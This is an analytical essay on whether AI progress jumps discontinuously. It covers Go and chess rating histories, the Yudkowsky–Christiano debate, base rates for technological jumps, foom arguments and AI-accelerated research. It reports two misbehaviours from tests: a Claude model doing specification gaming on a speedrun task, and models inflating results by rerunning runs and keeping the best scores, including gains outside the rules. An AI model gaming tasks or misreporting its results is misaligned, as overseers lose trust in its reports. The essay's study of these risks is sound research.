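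Brundage complained that people were relying on cherry-picked opinions when they said experts had thought the win was far off. But his own examples have the same problem. Nobody collected forecasts about Go systematically, and people are more likely to remember a forecast that came close. The three forecasts show that experts disagreed about the date, but they're weak evidence that trend lines are more accurate than expert judgment.

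### Yudkowsky's claim and Hanson's reply

On January 27, 2016, the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that very powerful AI might arrive soon. He said that neither Deep Blue nor self-driving cars had been such a sign. He was alarmed that a fairly general learning method had done so well at a game that people play largely by intuition. He took this to mean that human intelligence might be less complicated than many people hoped, and that current methods were reaching some of its foundations.

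Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether an AI system could quickly become far more capable than the rest of the world by repeatedly improving its own code. AlphaGo did not improve its own code, but Yudkowsky argued that it disproved the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve, because an algorithmic insight had produced a sudden gain.

Yudkowsky's evidence in January 2016 was weaker than he thought. He wrote that AlphaGo's creators had observed a break of at least a decade from the trend, but Silver and colleagues (2016) described expectations, writing that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away. The win came roughly on time by Yamashita's trend line. AlphaGo Zero provided better evidence in 2017, and Christiano later put it about ten years ahead of the Elo trend. But that jump came from a large increase in training compute as well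 as a new method, so it doesn't show what an insight can do by itself.

Hanson replied that Go is one narrow game and weak evidence about the general pace of software progress. His reply reflected an older disagreement about whether a few insights into a system's design matter more than a large amount of detailed content. A commenter gave an example that favors Hanson's side. A program had also recently beaten the best humans at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many small ones added the rest.

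The best answer to Hanson is that AlphaGo's approach also worked outside Go. Within two years AlphaZero used nearly the same method to beat the strongest programs in chess and shogi, and MuZero later extended it to Atari. The network design had come from image recognition. But in all of these games, a program can practice millions of times and find out exactly how well it did. Most useful work doesn't allow this, so success across many games is still limited evidence about software in general.

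Hanson's side also asked why one team would stay far ahead when others could build from the same published parts. The record partly supports this doubt. Volunteers reproduced AlphaZero in chess, and KataGo surpassed Facebook's version in Go with about one fiftieth of the training compute. But DeepMind had a large lead in 2016 and 2017. If a program could do much more than play Go, a lead of one or two years might matter a lot even if everyone caught up later.

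### Was Go a neglected problem?

Paul Christiano accepted that AlphaGo was a large leap but attributed it to the state of the field. Most earlier programs were the work of one or two people each, using modest computers. In such a field, many promising ideas are untried and much useful hardware is unused, so a large team with a large budget can make all those gains at once. In an established industry, many teams try each idea as soon as it looks promising, so a newcomer has less to gain and the leader's rivals are seldom far behind. Christiano therefore expected leaps to become rarer as AI grew into an industry.

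Budgets give one reason to believe him. AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much training compute as any AI system before it. Google could afford this because even the largest earlier projects had been cheap by its standards. A company that already spends a large part of its money on training can't multiply that spending by 22 in a year.

There is also some evidence that people saw the opportunity in advance. According to Brundage, the game developer Alex Champandard recalled a meeting of game AI experts about a year before the announcement. The experts had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organization could speed up progress in Go. This recollection came after the event, but it describes the opportunity that Christiano's explanation depends on.

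Critics can object that Christiano drew the line between neglected and crowded fields after he knew the result. According to Computer-go.info, a growing number of programmers had worked on Go full time since about 1990, increasingly in teams. Crazy Stone and Zen competed closely. Crazy Stone won the main Japanese tournament in 2013, and Zen won it in 2014. By late 2015 Facebook was working on Go too. Someone who looked at these facts just before DeepMind's announcement could reasonably have called Go crowded.

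Chess makes the line between crowded and uncrowded fields even harder to draw. Stockfish is a volunteer project, and computer chess is hardly an industry in terms of spending or salaries. Yet Stockfish's developers test ideas on thousands of borrowed processor cores. Adding neural evaluation gave only about two years' worth of progress. That supports Christiano if "crowded" means that people try many ideas, but not if it means that companies invest a lot of money.

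The same ambiguity affects language models. By 2024 they were the center of a large industry, yet o1 was still one to four years ahead of the earlier trend. That is much less than AlphaGo Zero's ten years, as Christiano would expect. However, laboratories had spent so little on reasoning training that they could then increase its compute about tenfold every few months. So a technique can be neglected even in a crowded field, and a forecaster who looks only at the size of the industry will miss it.

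A fair test would define crowding before anyone looked at the jumps in performance. It might measure crowding by the number of full-time developers, the amount they spend or the rating gap between the two best programs. Even then, game-playing AI has had only a handful of large changes in method, and DeepMind was responsible for several of them.

### Finding a smooth measure afterwards

The hindsight objection also applies to measures of progress, and Yudkowsky raised it about handicap stones. Christiano's graph of progress in stones predated AlphaGo, but the choice of measure still matters, since AlphaGo Zero's lead over the trend ranges from five or six years in stones to 38 years in Elo at the long-run average rate.

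An analyst who can try many measures will probably find one that looks smooth. If ten unrelated measures each had a 20% chance of looking smooth by luck, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one did. Measures of the same program are related, which lowers this chance but does not eliminate it.

Yudkowsky's side can make the same mistake in reverse, because some measure will nearly always show a jump. Within about a year, programs went from never beating the world's best Go players to almost always beating them. A steadily rising rating can produce the same pattern, as with the Hex programs described earlier.

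Measures that combine many activities usually look smooth. A participant in the discussion that followed Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation tried some simple models of economic growth and found that total output rose smoothly even when the models included technological changes that seemed very large. A leap in Go would not show up in output. So smooth economic growth is compatible with sudden leaps in particular abilities, and evidence of one doesn't refute the other.

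### Looking for predictions that would separate the views

Christiano responded to arguments about hindsight by asking for predictions. If Yudkowsky named some abilities, industries or benchmarks, Christiano would say how fast he expected them to improve, and they could see whose expectations fit better. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he thought the near future was hard to predict. He had said that the final stage of AI development might begin as early as 2022, but he regarded this as an admission of ignorance rather than a forecast.

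He did make one prediction, that a network about the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if someone found the right way to train it. He based this on how much GPT-3 seemed to understand, and he didn't say when it would happen. Christiano said that good translation from a model of that size wouldn't surprise him either, so the prediction could not test which of them was right.

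Another participant proposed a better test. OpenAI was reportedly planning a successor to GPT-3 that would be only slightly larger but improved in other ways. People who predicted performance from a model's size should expect a small advance, while those who believed in the power of new insights should expect a bigger one.

Reasoning models later nearly met these conditions, since they took only slightly more training compute than their predecessors. A forecast based on training compute alone would have missed most of o1's gain, while one based on past test scores would have been wrong by one to four years. This is therefore stronger evidence against predicting from compute than against extending performance trends, as Christiano does.

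It may still be impossible to settle the main dispute with forecasts. One reader thought that Yudkowsky expected progress to look mostly gradual until AI began to improve itself, so no successful forecast before then would change his mind. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had described AlphaGo and GPT-3 as surprises for people who expect gradual progress. The absence of leaps elsewhere has to count against Yudkowsky's view if a leap in Go counts in its favor.

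How much the leap in Go counts as evidence depends on what each view predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's view gave each game a 30% chance of such a leap, and Christiano's gave it 10%. One leap would multiply the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view by 3. Each game without a leap would multiply them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so four or five such games would cancel the effect of Go. Neither published probabilities like these, so we can't tell from the ratings how far anyone should have changed their mind.

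### What ratings can and cannot test

Researchers can use ratings to test the claim that progress always stays close to its earlier trend. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against that claim, even if its lead was several years shorter than Christiano estimated. Ratings can also show how quickly rivals catch up, if the programs play one another.

Ratings are less useful for judging what kind of player a program is, because they don't reveal whether a strong program has serious weaknesses. After AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky suggested that it was far stronger than any human but had bugs. A critic replied that it was just somewhat better than Lee. Five games are too few to tell who was right, since a 4–1 score implies a lead of about 240 Elo points with a very wide margin of error. KataGo later lost to attackers that amateurs can beat, which showed that a program can be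 far above human level and still have serious weaknesses.

The question of self-improvement lies outside the game record altogether. A participant in the 2021 discussion described a simple model that shows why. It can be written as

dA/dt = h + rA

where A is the quality of AI, h is how fast people improve it, and r is how much AI's own quality adds to the pace. Starting from zero, the solution is A = (h/r)·(e^(rt) − 1). If h is 10 points a year and r is 0.1, AI gains about 10.5 points in the first year, hardly more than the 10 it would gain with no self-improvement. In the thirty-first year it gains about 211. Progress becomes more than 20 times as fast without a jump at any point.

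For Go programs, r is close to zero, because a program that plays Go better is no better at writing the next program. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, but people wrote its learning rule and the program couldn't change it. Decades of Go ratings therefore contain information about h, including sudden changes in it, but almost none about r.

Christiano considered this equation too simple and expected growth to become faster than exponential once AI did most of the research. But he thought the change would begin gradually. He argued that when AI takes over the work, it should improve at about the pace people had set, because an AI that could do the work much faster would have taken over earlier. Yudkowsky doubted this and pointed to human evolution, in which he thought abilities had grown very quickly after passing some threshold.

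Christiano guessed that progress would be about twice as fast when AI did most of the research. METR's estimate for late 2026 is similar, with the pace doubled mostly by AI's own research. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Christiano was talking about efficiency and METR about capabilities. Christiano had also expected automated research to remain below human level for five years after 2021, but METR's estimate suggests that AI became useful for research sooner than he thought.

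## Forecasting jumps from new training methods

To forecast whether a new training method will cause a jump, one can start with how often jumps have happened and then adjust for the state of the field. The adjustment matters because the starting rate is very uncertain. Chess, shogi and Go together have had at most one clear jump of ten years, or perhaps two, depending on how one divides AlphaGo's progress.

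### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to the brightness of artificial light. Its researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, then looked for data on a measure that each advance should have improved. They found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends, and one of at least a hundred years in 15.

Jumps are much rarer than that in technology as a whole. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common they are. It counted 88 jumps but judged only 20 to be clear departures from a well-established trend. Among the events behind those clear cases, Grace (2020) found ten that caused a jump of over a hundred years and five that caused a jump of ten to a hundred years.

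Measures of how well a product does its job jumped less often than measures of a single feature, such as the height of a building. Jumps of ten years or more appeared in 13 of the 16 feature trends but only 2 of the 6 performance trends, and no performance trend had a jump of a hundred years. Playing strength is closer to a performance measure. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in an image recognition contest began the deep learning boom. It found no jump of ten years, but had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

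Some jumps also changed the pace of later progress. The highest known temperature for superconductivity was rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when it jumped by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Language models also improved faster after the first reasoning models, and a forecast that covers only the jump would miss that faster progress.

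### A yearly rate for chess, shogi and Go

The Swedish chess list covers 39 years, from 1984 to 2023. AI Impacts found no jump in it equal to ten years of progress up to 2018, and the top rating rose only slowly after that. In shogi, the Floodgate server has rated programs for 18 years. The closest to a ten-year jump there is AlphaZero's 400-point lead over the 2017 champion. Shogi programs later gained 67 points a year, and at that rate the lead equals about six years of progress. The shogi count is less certain than the chess count because it relies on a few ratings rather than a full yearly series.

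The Go record covers about 33 years, from the mid-1980s to 2017, when AlphaGo Zero appeared. Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead of the trend. The combined records therefore contain one jump in 90 years, or 1.1% per game per year. If jumps occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). Similar formulas for one or more jumps give a 95% range of 0.03% to 6.2% for the rate.

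Christiano's ten-year figure covers all the progress from the programs of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts compares each record only with the previous one, so it divides that progress into steps. The table shows how far each step was ahead of the trend, using both Christiano's past rate of 200 Elo points a year and the long-run average of 84.

| Step | Gain in Elo | Lead at 200 points a year | Lead at 84 points a year |
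|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | 1,215 | 5–6 years | 13–14 years |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 2.6 years | 6.7 years |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | 1,119 | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero | 327 | 0.9 years | 3.1 years |

At 200 points a year, no single step reaches ten years. At 84, both the first AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master do. So an analyst could reasonably count zero, one or two jumps in Go:

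| How Go is counted | Jumps | Years of records | Jumps per game per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jumps | 2 | 90 | 2.2% | 0.3–8.0% |
| The two merged into one | 1 | 90 | 1.1% | 0.03–6.2% |
| Steps too small to count | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0–4.1% |
| Go left out | 0 | 57 | 0% | 0–6.5% |

Leaving out Go lowers the estimate to zero but barely changes the upper limit, because only 57 years of data remain instead of 90. These ranges are still too narrow because the three games share methods. Neural evaluation spread from shogi to chess, and AlphaZero played all three games. Treating the games as one 42-year history with one jump gives a rate of 2.4% a year and an upper limit of 13%.

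To test the procedure, suppose a forecaster had used it at the end of 2014. The three games then had a combined 66 years of records and no jumps. Forecasters often add half an event to such a count, because a record without jumps doesn't prove that jumps are impossible. This gives a rate of 0.8% per game per year, or about a 7% chance of a jump in at least one of the games by the end of 2017, and Go did have one in that period. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2017 gives a 26% chance of another jump in the 15 years of chess and shogi records since then, and none occurred. Two forecasts are too few to show whether the procedure is reliable.

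Including Go in the sample also biases the rate upward, because people study Go partly because of its jump. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called the rise in Go ratings a particularly important claim to check. The same bias affects other technologies. According to a comment in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts investigated eight technologies from another researcher's list and found jumps in three. But seven of the eight were on that list as plausible big jumps, so the share among ordinary technologies is probably much lower. If seven more games had 30 years of ratings each and no jump, the rate for games would drop from 1.1% to 0.3% a year.

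Missing records, by contrast, bias the count of jumps downward. Programs for no-limit poker and Stratego went from losing to experts to beating them within a few years, but neither game has a rating series that could show whether this was a ten-year jump.

### Conditions that make a jump larger

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to how little had been invested earlier. This explanation no longer fits frontier AI as a whole, but it can still fit a single technique, as it did reasoning training in 2024. AI Impacts also considers earlier effort in the case of AlphaZero, which some people see as a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. If nobody had seriously tried to improve this ability before, the jump would be weak evidence about other fields.

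The amount of unused compute limits how much a new method can achieve immediately. In 1997 ordinary computers were already fast enough to play chess at the world champion's level, but nobody had the software. Laboratories now keep their chips busy, so frontier AI has unused compute only if a better method could get much more out of the same chips. Recent experience suggests that it could. MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, although other estimates are far lower. Nobody can measure how much compute today's methods leave unused until a better method exists.

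Exact feedback that is easy to produce lets a program practice millions of times. Frontier AI has such feedback in programming, much of mathematics, and some narrow parts of AI research, but not in most other work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on reducing the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record. It was also good at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of the task while missing the point.

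A first version can also improve quickly once developers start removing its inefficiencies. In Go, KataGo needed about one fiftieth of the training compute of an earlier program. For frontier AI, Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. A laboratory that improves a new method this quickly can turn a modest advance into a large one before revealing it.

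These conditions fit Go in 2015 very well, but analysts identified them partly by studying Go. Reasoning training is a better test of them. It was new, it had room for far more compute, a program could check many of the answers, and laboratories improved it quickly. Yet the first reasoning model was only one to four years ahead of the trend. The conditions therefore help forecasters judge where a jump is more likely, but not how large it will be.

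### Byrnes's case for a much larger jump

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a jump far beyond any in the game record. He thinks that language models will never be able to found and run a billion-dollar company without human help, but that someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning method that produces AI that can. He considers the human brain proof that such a method exists. The cortex seems to use roughly the same learning method throughout, the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

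Language models gained much of their ability quickly by imitating human text. Byrnes's method would have to build up to human understanding from scratch, so he expects it to look unimpressive for a long time. But he can't think of an obstacle that would stop it just above the human level without having stopped it earlier. He guesses that going from its first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. This might happen within a single training run, and it wouldn't require AI to improve itself. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system to human level.

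Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it. The history of Go fits his estimate of the time and effort well. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Zero was far beyond the best humans two years later. A team of 15 to 20 people working for two years amounts to 30 to 40 person-years. But the analogy doesn't support his guess about computing, since AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 specialized chips. AlphaZero also learned from a perfect simulation of each game, and no such simulation exists for founding a company.

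One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money can be made, but he lists a few, such as wheels on suitcases and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Even nuclear weapons were a jump only by some measures. AI Impacts found a jump in energy released per unit of weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but no clear jump in energy per dollar.

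Byrnes adds that even a simple idea can take a long time to find. Many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

AI Impacts had considered a similar argument, that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. It replied that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps. To be convinced, it would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

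Another problem for Byrnes is that some methods work better at larger scales, so a small team might test the right idea and see no benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments explained less than a factor of 10, and it estimated that other known improvements add less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest that it could explain came from methods that work better at scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to such methods and concludes that researchers need a lot of computing to find and test them.

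Davidson objected that researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. Josephson replied that a leading laboratory's "small" experiments may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Neither of them describes research that would fit on a gaming graphics card. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answered that language models need so much scale because they depend so heavily on data and computing, and that a brain-like method would not need that scale. That is possible, but his evidence is his own estimate of how much computation the brain does.

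Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how soon another method might appear. One argued that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so there is little reason to expect its discovery in the next five or ten years. Another replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for the relevant experiments. This reader estimated that a training run with as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Many groups could then afford to experiment at that scale.

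If early versions of the new method were useful, large laboratories would notice them and spend heavily on improving them, which would make the change more gradual. This happened in Go, where neural networks had already raised rival programs by several ranks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Byrnes expects no such warning, because he thinks developers would reach superintelligence before they sold anything. His disagreement with people who expect gradual progress is partly about whether a weak version of the method would be worth using.

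### AI systems that speed up AI research

Other researchers expect progress to become sudden because AI takes over AI research. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. Many models of this process depend on a ratio,

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

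In these models, if r is above 1, each improvement makes enough further improvement possible to speed up progress, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

Scale-dependent methods can make r look too high. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that cuts the necessary compute by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in runs 100,000 times as large. If laboratories discover the method while their runs are small, much of its eventual benefit comes from buying more chips and would be missing if the supply of chips were fixed. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, but this depends on a guess that AI companies measure their progress every few months, a period in which compute doesn't grow very much.

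METR has the most direct evidence on how much AI already speeds up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. But the estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

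Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, set at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since a single doubling doesn't show that another will follow. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

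Even without compounding, a faster pace affects how forecasters measure jumps. Two years at double speed bring as much progress as four years at the old rate, so models would end up two years ahead of the old trend without any sudden advance.

A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI systems are still poor at inventing new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Their results were compared with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

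Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and removed gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also reported inflated results because they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Newer models that apparently remembered SDPO did better but still didn't match it, so both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are difficult.

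One task can't show how good AI systems are at research in general, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. AI has also done more of the work in other cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained another model by itself. Post-training a model means carrying out a known kind of procedure, while Epoch AI's test required a new one. A method can also succeed in a small experiment and then fail in a company's own training system. *Anthropic's Claude AARs hit 0.97*, from gentic.news, reports that this happened to a method Claude found.

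AI systems can speed up research considerably before they can invent a major new method. So far they seem more likely to speed up the work of refining existing methods, which makes progress faster without necessarily causing a jump.

### Separating spending from method

When a laboratory announces a much better model, a forecaster first has to find out what the old method would have achieved with the same amount of computing. Davidson uses a hypothetical example to describe how a company could do this. The company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 method would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 method and only 10^25 operations, the amount it used in 2025.

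| Run with the 2026 method | Compute used | Compute the 2025 method would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 |
| At the 2025 budget | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |

The total advance is worth ten times the 2025 budget. Higher spending contributes a factor of 3, the new method contributes 2.5 at the old budget, and the remaining 1.33 appears only when the company uses the new method at the larger scale. This last factor resembles the extra Elo points that a new chess engine gains on a new computer. An outsider who sees only the scores could wrongly attribute the entire advance to the new method.

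The comparison should also hold constant the compute used for each move, since a model given more can score higher without a better training method. Training data can also differ, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what people call algorithmic progress includes gains from better data.

Tests at several small budgets can reveal whether a method will matter more at scale. Davidson's hypothetical method has a gain of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in runs 100,000 times as large, so its gain grows by a factor of about 1.3 with each tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory could notice this by running the method at two small budgets, one ten times the other, and finding gains of 1.1 and 1.42. But if the measured growth factor is off by 10% in either direction, the predicted gain at the largest scale could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.4 instead of 4. Testing at a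 third or fourth budget would reduce this uncertainty and show whether the advantage was leveling off.

Ablations, which remove one change at a time, help identify what caused a gain. Each version should get the same compute and several runs, so that extra compute or luck isn't mistaken for a better method. Researchers should also test the full combination, because improvements can overlap, as in small language models, or reinforce one another, as KataGo's seem to have done.

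A forecaster should take the possibility of a jump more seriously if the new method's advantage grows as budgets increase, if the old method has stopped improving, and if laboratories still spend little on the new method compared with what they could afford. The last condition held for reasoning training in late 2024. Early success on one narrow test is much weaker evidence, especially if the developers tuned the method on that test.

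Companies rarely publish how their older methods scale, so outsiders usually can't calculate what the old method would have achieved. Secrecy can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a laboratory improves its models every month but releases only one a year, the public sees no progress for most of the year and then sees all of it at once. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, but the public saw only the finished program.

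Even researchers with special access can share only part of what they learn. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, it said that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous year's compute budget. Outsiders could then separate the effect of a new method from the effect of more spending on compute, without learning how the method works.
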